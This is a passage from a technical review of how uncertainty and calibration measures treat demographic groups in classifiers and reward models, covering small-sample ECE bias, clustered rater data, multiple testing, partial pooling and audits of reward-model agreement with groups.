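The comparison covered four groups: men and women with incomes above and below the threshold. Women above the threshold were the smallest group in the training data and had the largest share of highly uncertain predictions. Among the other three groups, smaller groups also had larger shares of highly uncertain predictions. As training continued, the share of women above the threshold whose predicted class changed at least once was nearly twice that of any other group.

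However, income is the answer the model predicts, so it can't be used as an input to identify group members. Sorting people by the true answer selects women for whom the typical prediction is wrong or close to the borderline. The equivalent in preference data would be a group of women who picked the less popular response. The result is good evidence that rare combinations of group and answer get unstable predictions, but weak evidence about women as a whole.

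In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) grouped people by attributes alone. They used a Bayesian neural network to predict reoffending in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records, and averaged the uncertainty over each group. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predictions across ten samples from the network.

| Group | People in the dataset | Mean epistemic uncertainty | Accuracy | Reoffenders the model missed |
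|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,175 | 0.0003 | 77% | 67% |
| Men | 4,997 | 0.0006 | 68% | 39% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.0004 | 68% | 66% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.0006 | 70% | 25% |
| Under 25 | 1,347 | 0.0010 | 64% | 32% |
| 25 to 45 | 3,532 | 0.0005 | 71% | 44% |
| Over 45 | 1,293 | 0.0002 | 75% | 54% |

Group size doesn't determine epistemic uncertainty in Kuzucu and colleagues' results. Women make up 19% of the dataset and have half the uncertainty of men. The White group is smaller than the Black group and also has lower uncertainty. The dataset contains slightly more people under 25 than over 45, yet uncertainty is more than four times as high for the younger group. Kuzucu and colleagues describe the result for young people as a lack of data according to the model's behaviour. Under that interpretation, high epistemic uncertainty counts as a lack of data whatever the group's actual size,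 so the result can't confirm that underrepresented groups get high uncertainty.

A flag based on this average would direct attention to men, for whom the model is less accurate overall. But it would miss the two thirds of female reoffenders whom the model wrongly predicts won't reoffend, so whether the flag looks useful depends on which errors matter.

Part of the pattern may come from measuring disagreement in probabilities rather than log odds. A change of 0.1 in the log odds moves a prediction of 50% by about 2.5 points and a prediction of 90% by about 0.9. Two groups with the same spread in log odds can therefore have different spreads in probability if one group's predictions are closer to 50%. In COMPAS, the groups with higher epistemic uncertainty also have higher aleatoric uncertainty, which fits this explanation. For a reward model, comparing the spread of score differences would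 avoid the problem.

Kuzucu and colleagues also built artificial datasets in which both groups had the same number of examples. In one, the model was 95% accurate for each group, but epistemic uncertainty was 2.75 times as high for the group whose examples were more widely scattered. This supports the premise that uncertainty rises where few examples resemble the input. It also shows that a group's size is a poor guide to how isolated its examples are, and that higher uncertainty needn't mean more errors. In another dataset, epistemic uncertainty was the same for both groups and aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same, yet accuracy was 74% for one and 93% for the other. The test sets held fewer than 100 examples, so the accuracies are rough, but the gap of 19 percentage points is large enough to take seriously, and the uncertainty estimates did not reveal it.

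### When disagreement marks the better-served group

Ensemble disagreement can also be higher for the group that the ensemble serves better. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on face photographs and chest X-rays. They compared each ensemble with its average member and measured how much the members' predictions differed within each group.

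When the task was to decide whether a person was at least 40 years old, ensembling raised overall accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The true positive rate rose for men, who already had the advantage, and stayed level for women, which widened the gap by 1.7 points. False positives fell for both groups, but more for women. Disagreement among the models differed more between groups in tasks where ensembling changed the gaps between those groups than in tasks where it didn't.

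To test the cause, Schweighofer and colleagues made an artificial task from pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input contained two pictures, which were identical for one group and different pictures of the same type of garment for the other. The ensemble members disagreed more on the group with different pictures because each member could rely on either picture or on a mixture of both. Averaging their predictions improved the results for that group and made no significant difference for the other. In further tests, making the second picture more informative increased both the disagreement and the gap between the groups in how much they benefited from averaging.

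Ensemble members can disagree even when training data isn't scarce, because an input can contain several useful clues and each member may have learned to use different ones. A long, detailed prompt in a common language might cause this kind of disagreement among reward models, though nobody seems to have checked. If it does, low disagreement on a group's prompts could mean that all the members are relying on the same poor clue.

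### Whether uncertainty finds the disputed cases

High uncertainty could also work as an indirect flag, because pairs that divide groups should produce disagreement among raters. A model that was uncertain about disputed pairs would at least draw attention to the right text. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models are uncertain about such pairs, but without information about the raters' groups.

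Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets with several raters per pair. Raters disagreed substantially on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In a hand-checked sample, differences over things such as length, format and the meaning of a vague request were far more common than rater errors. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and checked whether a small score difference, which corresponds to a choice probability near 50%, identified the disputed pairs.

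Reward-model uncertainty did no better than chance at identifying pairs on which raters disagreed. For Bradley–Terry models trained on every individual choice, the AUROC was 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. One reason is that these models favour a response strongly even when raters are split. A regression model trained on average HelpSteer2 scores gave a mean score difference of 1.57 to pairs with a clear, agreed winner, 1.34 to pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 to agreed ties. It separated ties from other pairs much better than it separated disputes from clear wins.

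Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better. The version that gives each response a mean and a variance reached AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss in accuracy. It was trained on whether each rater preferred a response slightly or strongly. Fixed cut-offs between these answers set the scale of the variance, which plain choices can't do. A model that predicts the spread of scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even at 0.65, many disputed pairs rank below agreed ones. These results also concern disagreement among all raters. If a minority group supplies one rater in ten, most pairs with four raters have at most one rater from that group, and many have none.

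Results for a moderation classifier are similar. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, five people rated the severity of each cyberbullying comment. The rank correlation between the classifier's confidence and the raters' disagreement was about 0.12. The positive sign would mean that the classifier was slightly more confident on disputed comments, but its uncertainty identified those comments slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.54). Two general language models did no better, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.15.

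The model nevertheless made errors 1.9 times as often on contested comments, which made up about three quarters of the data, as on the others. Its uncertainty didn't predict which comments would be contested.

The emotion classifier of Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave a somewhat stronger signal. Its aleatoric uncertainty correlated with disagreement among the people who labelled the photographs (0.30), while its epistemic uncertainty did not (−0.03), as the definitions imply. A developer who wants to find preferences that divide raters should therefore look at aleatoric uncertainty, but ensemble methods for reward models mostly report epistemic uncertainty.

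### Two groups and one predicted distribution

Predicting the full distribution of answers may not solve the problem, even though the distribution would include the minority's answers. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* tested how well this approach serves men and women on EPIC, a dataset of ironic and non-ironic texts that records the raters' gender. The majority verdicts of men and women differed on 26% of the texts, but overall rates would have hidden this difference almost completely, because men called 32% of the texts ironic and women 30%.

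The table gives the Brier score of each model's predictions against the distribution of labels within each gender. Lower is better.

| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| The same model after calibration | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| Trained on the label distribution | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

Calibration produced most of the improvement, and training on the distribution added a small but statistically significant gain for each gender. The gap between genders stayed the same. Like a pooled reward model, this model makes a single forecast for each text, so it can't fit men's and women's labels separately.

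The remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents women worse. Each group's distribution comes from a small sample of raters, and sparser or more scattered labels raise the lowest score any model could reach. EPIC also covers only irony, where the stakes are low, and compares only two groups.

### What abstention does to the gap between groups

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) found that abstention could raise a classifier's average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. *FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) tested abstention on five tabular datasets, including COMPAS and two about income, and compared several uncertainty estimates with a control that abstained at random.

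Removing the most uncertain cases reduced overall error, which random abstention didn't, but its effect on differences between groups was erratic. In one of the income datasets, a model that answered every case had an error rate of 22% and a gap of 0.17 in equalised odds, a measure of how far error rates differ between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. With the best uncertainty estimate, the model answered 83% of cases, the error rate fell to 18%, and the gap was 0.15. Random abstention also gave a gap of 0.15, but the error rate stayed at 22%. All these gaps varied by about 0.05 between runs. The difference in how often the two groups received a positive prediction changed little, from 0.18 to 0.19.

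Rosenblatt and Witter chose how many cases to remove by minimising a combination of overall error and both gaps, which should have favoured abstention in the comparison. But standard fairness methods that answered every case did better on most of the fairness measures. One of them cut the equalised-odds gap to 0.08 with an error rate of 23%.

These gaps don't directly measure how well uncertainty ranks errors within each group. A model could rank errors equally well for both groups and still give them positive predictions at different rates, especially if their true outcomes differ. The result is most useful as a reason not to assume that when overall error falls, it falls for every group.

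Which cases the system flags can also depend on arbitrary settings. Rosenblatt and Witter varied the maximum depth of the decision trees in their models, which hardly affected accuracy, and recorded how much the uncertainty estimate for each person changed. One method scores uncertainty from 0 to 1 according to how evenly an ensemble's votes split. In four of the five datasets, its score for the most affected person had a standard deviation of about 0.45, so that score could go from almost certain to almost completely uncertain with no change in the data. Simpler estimates varied much less, with standard deviations of about 0.06 to 0.13.

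*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* recommends using confidence to choose which comments go to moderators, based on an abstention test that did not separate results by group. When the system deferred 30% of comments, its accuracy on the rest was 77.0%, and adding perfect knowledge of rater disagreement raised this only to 77.2%. But accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so if a group's raters are usually outvoted, a prediction can count as correct even when everyone in that group rejects it. An abstention test meant to protect the group has to score the remaining predictions against the group's own answers.

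## Separating a real gap from sampling noise and differences in prompts

A group that is scarce in the training data is usually scarce in the test data too, so it can look badly calibrated purely by chance. The most common measure of calibration makes this more likely.

### Why small groups get a higher ECE

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages absolute differences, so chance deviations in either direction add up across bins instead of cancelling. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives the expected error in each bin for a perfectly calibrated model as √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.8σ, where σ is the standard error of the bin's accuracy.

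Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right about 70% of the time, and a researcher sorts 100 choices into ten equal bins. Each bin holds ten choices, so the standard deviation of a bin's accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.145, and the expected ECE is about 0.12. With 10,000 choices, the expected ECE is about 0.012. Comparing a group of 100 choices with a group of 10,000 would show a calibration gap of about 0.10 even though the model is perfectly calibrated for both.

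| Choices in the group | Expected ECE, perfectly calibrated | Expected ECE, 10 points overconfident in every bin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With 100 choices, real overconfidence of 10 points raises the expected ECE by only about 0.03, roughly the standard deviation between random samples. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) cites a simulation in which, with little data, a perfectly calibrated model got a higher ECE than a mediocre one.

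The bias in ECE is greatest for well-calibrated models. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 cases and 15 bins, and ECE consistently indicated large errors. By contrast, the language model in *The Confidence Trap* (2026) was badly miscalibrated on a gender-bias test, and reducing the sample from 500 items to 50 raised its average ECE only from 0.240 to 0.263. The standard deviation between samples grew from 0.008 to 0.038, though part of that growth is artificial because samples of 500 from only 771 items overlap heavily. So the better a reward model's calibration, the more a difference in group size can distort a comparison between groups.

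### Measures that allow for group size

The simplest remedy is to draw random subsamples of equal size from each group, compute ECE on each subsample, and average each group's results over many draws. If the smallest group has 300 choices, each ECE is computed from 300 choices. All the figures will still be too high, but by more similar amounts.

Debiased estimators subtract the error that noise is expected to add. For squared calibration error, the correction in each bin is the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, divided by the number of choices minus one. In a bin of ten choices with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the squared difference is 0.010 and the correction is 0.6 × 0.4 / 9 = 0.027. The corrected estimate is negative, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) offers a similar correction for ordinary ECE but describes it as a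 heuristic. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), tests based on the uncorrected estimator reject well-calibrated models too often.

The choice of bins matters less, but it still affects the estimate. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, compared the two methods on 1,248 group-level results and found that they differed by 0.010 on average and by 0.069 at most. The audit also reports that the worst bin was off by 0.34 on average, about five times the mean ECE, and treats this as a sign of severe local miscalibration. Some of that error could be noise, because in the example with 100 choices, even a perfectly calibrated model's worst bin out of ten would be off by more than 0.26 about half the time.

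A calibration slope doesn't use bins, and sampling noise moves it up about as often as down. If every prediction were 70%, the slope's standard error would be about 0.26 with 100 choices and 0.026 with 10,000. A small group's slope is therefore imprecise, but it doesn't consistently make the model look worse. Parikh and colleagues chose recalibration intercepts and average bias over ECE for this reason, although an intercept is not very informative about preferences when the responses are in random order.

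A researcher can also keep ECE and simulate what it would be if the model were calibrated:

1. Take the group's actual pairs and the model's predicted probabilities.
2. Draw an artificial choice for each pair using those probabilities. A prediction of 80% produces the favoured response 80% of the time.
3. Compute ECE on the artificial choices.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and see how often the artificial ECE is at least as high as the real one.

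In the 100-choice example, an ECE of 0.14 would be unremarkable, and only values above about 0.16 would fall in the top 5%. This tests whether the model is calibrated for the group, not whether it is worse calibrated for that group than for others. A model that is overconfident for everyone would fail the test in every large group. To test for a gap, the researcher should first correct the predictions with one curve fitted to all groups, then draw the artificial choices from the corrected probabilities.

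Even a better calibration measure can't show whether a gap is real if the test set is too small. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) tested two risk models with a measure that combined debiasing with an adaptive number of bins. The first model predicted reoffending among young people in Catalonia. They tested it on about 930 people and examined 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 members, but the uncertainty was too high to say reliably whether the model was fair. The second predicted depression from a national registry, and every group had at least 2,000 test cases. Some groups clearly had worse calibration than others, and the worse-calibrated groups tended to be small. This is some evidence that small groups can have real calibration problems, though it comes from medical records rather than preference data.

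### Repeated choices by the same people

All these calculations treat the choices as independent, but repeated choices by one rater usually aren't. The standard adjustment is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of choices per rater and r is the correlation between the model's errors on two choices by the same person. Dividing the number of choices by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

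Suppose 30 raters make about 19 choices each, or about 580 in total, and r is 0.1. The design effect is about 2.8, so the 580 choices give as much information as about 205 independent ones. If choices go the predicted way 70% of the time, the standard error of the group's frequency rises from 1.9 percentage points to 3.2. An error of 5 points is then about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance, whereas an analysis that treated the choices as independent would put it at 2.6.

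Collecting more choices from the same raters adds little. Doubling the choices per rater would raise the effective sample from 205 to about 243, while doubling the raters would raise it to about 410. With r at 0.1, the effective sample from 30 raters can never exceed 300, however many choices they make. The value of r will vary by dataset and measure, so researchers should estimate it rather than assume 0.1.

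The bootstrap can account for this clustering without a formula. For a group of 30 raters, the researcher draws 30 raters at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of a rater's choices each time that rater is drawn. The researcher then computes the calibration slope, repeats both steps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the slopes as the interval. Drawing individual choices instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow. Intervals based on only a few raters also tend to be too narrow. The method suits slopes better than ECE, because resampling adds noise and noise raises ECE.

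Ratings of the same item are also clustered. If one DICES conversation is unusually confusing, the model may be wrong about it for every rater in a group. Showing that a result holds for new conversations as well as new raters therefore requires resampling both.

Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a separate interval for each group and letting domain experts decide which differences matter. This is useful, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. When both groups judged the same items, the researcher should also bootstrap the difference between the groups, which can give a more precise estimate because both groups faced the same hard conversations.

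### Testing many groups

Testing every combination of gender, age and ethnicity in DIVE means testing 30 groups. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Picking out the worst group causes the same problem. If every group had a standard error of 3.2 points and no real calibration error, the worst of the 30 would appear off by more than 7 points about half the time.

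Striking examples need the same caution. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) opens with a chatbot conversation that mentions a lynching tree. Of the 104 raters, 25 were White and 23 were Black, and 36% of the White raters but 70% of the Black raters called it unsafe. This difference is about 2.5 standard errors, enough to pass a 5% test on its own. But the conversation appears to come from DICES-350, where about 18 of the 350 conversations would pass that test by chance if the two groups never differed. The history of racist violence makes it plausible that the groups really differ here, and it is a better reason to believe so than the significance test.

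The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 30 groups needs a p-value below 0.0017. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.0017, the next with 0.0033, the next with 0.005 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. If the smallest three were 0.001, 0.003 and 0.004 and the others were large, Bonferroni would accept one and Benjamini–Hochberg would accept all three. However, on average up to 5% of the results Benjamini–Hochberg accepts may be false. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports significance both with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and with no correction, because statisticians disagree about how strict exploratory research should be.

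*GRASP* measures how much raters agree within and between groups, on DICES-350 and on a dataset of offensive posts. To test whether a result could be chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues use a permutation test, which shuffles the demographic profiles between raters but leaves each rater's answers unchanged. A rater listed as an older White man might be relabeled as a young Black woman but keep all 350 safety judgments. They recompute the statistic after each shuffle and obtain the p-value by counting how often it is more extreme than the real value. Because each person's answers stay together, the test doesn't assume that those answers are independent of each other. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) uses the same procedure with political leanings as well as demographics.

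To apply the test to calibration gaps, the researcher computes every group's gap after each shuffle and records the largest. If the largest gap in the original data exceeds 95% of the recorded gaps, it is significant even after allowing for the search through all the groups.

### Small groups in a study of emulated voters

Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, provide a good test of these ideas, although the language models they studied imitated voters and were not reward models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, short profiles of real Americans from surveys of the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Each profile listed race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The models predicted each person's vote. Qi and colleagues then compared each group's predicted Democratic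 share with the share it had reported, which measures error in the group's average rather than calibration.

In 2020 both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly. Their largest error for any racial group was for Native Americans. Claude overestimated this group's Democratic share by 13.5 points and Llama by 13.6. The 95% intervals exclude zero, but the group had only 89 people, so each person counts for more than one percentage point. Claude's error was 12.4 points in a single run and 13.5 when Qi and colleagues took the majority of five runs, a net difference of one voter. The 2012 and 2016 surveys each had fewer than 30 Native American respondents with complete data, so Qi and colleagues couldn't check whether the error recurs.

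Repeating the predictions doesn't help with this problem, because five predictions for each of 89 people still provide evidence about only 89 people. Repetition does rule out randomness in the model's output as the cause of the errors, since Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for over 99% of voters.

The errors by gender are much more convincing. Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points in the three elections, and Llama also underestimated it each time. These are large groups (there were 1,205 White men alone in 2012), and the error has the same direction in three separate surveys.

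Qi and colleagues then divided each racial group by gender, and Claude's largest error rose in every election. Smaller groups give noisier estimates, so the largest error would probably have risen somewhat even if gender made no difference. To find out how much, they shuffled the gender labels within each racial group 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps the group sizes and the overall error for each race fixed, so it tests whether gender adds error beyond this noise, but it does not test the racial errors themselves.

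| Election | Claude's largest error by race | By race and gender | p-value from the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5.1 points | 13.9 points | 0.010 |
| 2016 | 7.1 points | 17.5 points | 0.025 |
| 2020 | 13.5 points | 14.3 points | 1.00 |

The p-value of 1.00 means that every shuffle produced an error at least as large as the real one. Claude was off by 13.5 points for Native Americans as a whole, so however the shuffle divides them, one half must be off by at least that much. In the real division, the errors for men and women happened to be almost equal.

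Changing the model's input gave further evidence that some of the errors are real. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the 2020 profiles, Claude's largest error by gender fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points. Removing education cut the largest error by education from 10.9 to 3.9 points. Both comparisons use the same voters, so differences between samples can't explain the improvement. But removing race raised the average error by race from 4.3 to 6.1 points. Including a demographic label can therefore make a model's predictions for that group better or worse, depending on how much weight the model gives the label.

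### Topics, language and the way people answer

A gap that is unlikely to be sampling noise can still have several causes. In PRISM, one possible cause is that groups asked about different things, and a permutation test doesn't rule this out.

Suppose a model's calibration error is 14 points on abortion and 4 points on travel, regardless of who asks. If half of one group's prompts and a tenth of another's are about abortion, and the rest are about travel, the groups' average errors are 9 and 5 points. Reweighting both groups to the same mix of topics removes the gap. Researchers can do this on real data using PRISM's topic categories. The unadjusted gap still matters because the first group gets less reliable predictions on the questions it asks, but the remedy would be better data on abortion rather than more raters from that group.

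The best way to check whether language explains a gap is to compare choices that the same kind of raters made in two languages, such as Indian raters working in English and in another language. Another option is to translate the prompts and responses into English and score them again, keeping the raters' original choices. If the slope moves close to 1, the gap probably came from the language rather than the group's preferences. A bad translation could also change which response is better, so bilingual raters should check a sample.

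Differences in how raters use a scale can affect safety scores, but not choices between two responses. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) separately measures whether items that a rater scores higher are more likely to be real violations, and whether the rater gives violations higher scores than harmless items. If a group passes both tests but scores everything one point higher than other groups, it differs from them in how it uses the scale. Moving the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" for that group should remove most of the gap.

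Deciding what counts as a real violation is difficult. Mishra and colleagues use either trained raters who follow fixed guidelines or the rest of the crowd as the standard. A group with a distinct view of harm would do badly against both standards, and a researcher could mistake its disagreement for poor use of the scale.

Inconsistent answers lower the calibration slope even when the model predicts a group's preferences correctly. Suppose 80% of a group firmly prefer one response, as the model predicts, but raters click the wrong button 10% of the time. The observed frequency is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, which corresponds to a slope of 0.75. Researchers could measure this inconsistency by showing raters some pairs twice. With a 10% error rate, raters would give the same answer both times in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Researchers could estimate the error rate from that 82%, then use it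 to correct the observed 74% to the true 80%.

Repeated pairs also help to distinguish people who answer inconsistently from a group whose members disagree with each other. If members disagree but each has a firm view, most will repeat their answer. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a study of image safety, found an average reliability of only 0.25 within demographic groups, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It used the *GRASP* index, which divides agreement inside a group by agreement with outsiders. The highest value for any broad group was 1.11, for Black raters, and it remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Group membership was therefore informative, but members agreed with each other only slightly more than with outsiders.

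Researchers can use items rated by several groups to check how one group's preferences differ from the others'. Temperature scaling could mostly correct the calibration gap if the group prefers the same responses by narrower margins, but not if it often prefers the opposite ones.

### Partial pooling and what it can hide

For very small groups, a researcher can combine the group's own result with the average for all groups. This is called partial pooling, and *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* uses Bayesian multilevel models, which work this way, to study safety ratings. In a simple version, the weight on the group's own estimate is

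τ² / (τ² + s²)

where τ is the standard deviation of true values between groups and s is the standard error of the group's estimate. Suppose slopes average 0.9 across groups and τ is 0.1. A small group with a slope of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.2, so its pooled estimate is 0.82. A large group with the same slope and a standard error of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.8 and a pooled estimate of 0.58.

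These estimates are more accurate than the raw ones on average across many groups, and they keep a few small groups with unlucky samples from dominating a list of the worst results. But if the small group's true slope is 0.5, partial pooling has made a serious problem look mild. The method assumes that a group is probably like the others unless its data show otherwise, and an underrepresented group has the least data to show a difference. The value of τ also comes mostly from groups large enough to measure, which may be more alike than the small ones.

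A researcher should therefore publish the raw slope, its interval and the number of raters next to the pooled estimate. Pooling towards similar groups can also help. A model might estimate the slope for older Indian women from the results for older raters, Indian raters and women, then adjust it using the group's own data. This protects against noise but would still understate a problem specific to older Indian women.

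The only real solution is to recruit more raters. Petersen and colleagues argue that representation in the test set matters at least as much as representation in the training set. If each rater makes 19 choices and the correlation is 0.1, a study would need about 97 raters from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point error. Most of PRISM's country studies have far fewer.

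## Whether size or demography explains who is badly predicted

A reward model can predict a group badly because the group has few raters in the data, because its members want different things from the majority, or because they disagree with one another. Many groups meet all three conditions, but each can occur alone, and each affects calibration and coverage differently.

### Small, different or divided

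Suppose left-handed people make up 5% of raters and have the same preferences as everyone else. The probabilities from a model trained on all raters together would be as accurate for them as for right-handed people, and a 90% interval would contain 90% of their scores. Their small number is a problem only if a developer treats them separately, for example by setting a coverage threshold from just a few of their scores.

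Now suppose two groups each supply half the raters. Everyone in the first group scores a certain kind of response at 80, and everyone in the second scores it at 20. A model that predicts the average predicts 50, and a threshold of 30 points covers everyone in both groups, but the resulting interval of 20 to 80 is nearly useless. If the groups also make opposite choices between two responses, the model predicts 50% for each response. With the responses in random order, each group picks the first one half the time, so the model is calibrated for both. Its log loss is still 0.69, while a model that knew the rater's group could get 0.

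If the first group supplies 95% of the raters instead, the predicted score rises to 77. The errors are then 3 points for the large group and 57 for the small one. A single threshold of 3 points gives 95% coverage overall, but it covers everyone in the large group and nobody in the small one. The choice probability becomes 95%, which is 5 points too low for the large group and 95 points too high for the small one. Different tastes therefore produce a large calibration gap mainly when one group heavily outnumbers the other.

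Disagreement within a group can reduce its coverage even if the group is large and its average preferences are typical. Suppose two equal-sized groups both give a response an average score of 50, with roughly bell-shaped scores, but the standard deviation is 10 points in one group and 30 in the other. An interval of about 38.5 points either side of 50 covers 90% of scores overall, but almost 100% in the group that mostly agrees and 80% in the divided one. Choice probabilities can still be calibrated despite disagreement. If every group splits 60/40 on a pair of responses and the model predicts 60%, it is calibrated for all of them, though it can't predict more than 60% of the choices correctly.

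Real groups can also be badly predicted without being scarce, as men were in Qi and colleagues' study of emulated voters.

### Agreement with nine reward models

Two audits published in 2025 compared reward models with the views of demographic groups. They measured agreement and bias, not uncertainty.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on PRISM. It turned each participant's scores into pairs of responses and counted how often the reward model ranked a pair the same way as the participant. For each of nine attributes, it subtracted the lowest group's agreement rate from the highest group's. The table gives these gaps in percentage points, with the average calculated from the paper's published figures.

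| Attribute | Smallest gap | Average gap | Largest gap | Models with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 11.6 | 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 2.7 | 5.9 | 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 5.8 | 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 7 of 9 |
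| Gender | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

Chance tends to widen the gap between the highest and lowest groups when some groups are tiny. This may explain why English proficiency has a larger average gap than age but fewer significant results. The gap for religion may also be too large, because followers of folk religions are counted as a separate group.

The significance tests appear to count every pair as a separate observation, although each participant contributed many, so the p-values are probably too small. The strongest results, such as one model's p-value of about 10⁻²⁰ for location, would likely remain significant after a correction.

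Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that the gaps may arise because companies hire many of their raters in a few regions with good English and low wages. They didn't test this. Developers often don't document who supplied the preferences behind a reward model, which prevents auditors from comparing a group's agreement rate with its share of the training data.

There is better evidence that preferences differ. PRISM participants also rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity, safety and factual accuracy. Their answers differed most by religion, location and ethnicity, the same three attributes that Li, Fang and colleagues identify as most important for agreement. Black participants tended to rate creativity, diversity and personalisation higher. The match is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out scarcity, because the same groups could also be rare in the training data.

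An agreement gap doesn't imply a calibration gap. A model that agrees with one group on 65% of pairs and another on 55% could still be calibrated for both if its average confidence is 65% on the first group's pairs and 55% on the second's. If its average confidence is 60% for both groups, it is underconfident for the first and overconfident for the second. Li, Fang and colleagues compare only rankings, so their results are consistent with either case.

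### Who looks well aligned

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with the opinions of 60 groups in surveys by the Pew Research Center, and with those of groups in PRISM. The method gives a reward model a survey question with each possible answer in turn, then converts the rewards into probabilities:

P(answer) = e^(reward of that answer) / sum of e^(reward) over all answers

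Elle measured the distance between these probabilities and each group's actual answers, then rescaled it so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 the worst possible match.

The choice of model affected the result more than the choice of group. For PRISM participants as a whole, the alignment score ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across seven models. But different models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. On the Pew questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, reaching 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. Ethnic gaps can therefore be common even if the ethnic group that does worst varies between models. This is compatible with Li, Fang and colleagues finding significant gaps in all nine of their models.

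The best-aligned groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with stronger political ideologies ranked poorly. Disadvantaged groups therefore did not always fare worst in these rankings.

Disagreement within groups could explain part of this pattern. Suppose a reward model gives each of two answers 50%. A group that splits 55/45 gets an alignment score of 0.95, and a group that splits 90/10 gets 0.60. The divided group looks better represented only because its members disagree. People with strong ideologies may answer political questions more uniformly than others, which would lower their scores even if the model had no political leaning. Elle's rankings don't separate this effect from a real preference for one group's opinions.

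Elle also prompted the reward models to represent a particular group, using a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a question and answer about the person. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group at least as well without the added text. Putting a group label in the prompt is evidently a poor substitute for using labels to train on each group's choices, as MC-STL does.

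A separate test for stereotypes found no common pattern. Some models gave higher scores to stereotyped answers, while others gave higher scores to responses that said the answer was unknown. Elle collected most of the results in the third quarter of 2024 on models from 2023, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest. But Li, Fang and colleagues also found group differences in later models, including one built on Llama 3.2.

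### Higher error in groups with more people

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Demographic Pluralism* that, in low-resource countries, the third of groups with the largest population weights had 13.8% higher prediction error than the third with the smallest. This seems to contradict the expectation that small groups are predicted least accurately.

Their system isn't a reward model. It uses language models to estimate how a country's population would answer a survey question, in four steps:

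1. Build groups from combinations of age, gender and other relevant attributes, such as religion or education.
2. Give each group a weight by multiplying the population shares of its attributes. If half the population are women and a fifth have degrees, women with degrees get a weight of 10%.
3. Write several opinions that members of the group might hold, and predict an answer distribution from each.
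4. Average the distributions within each group, then across groups.

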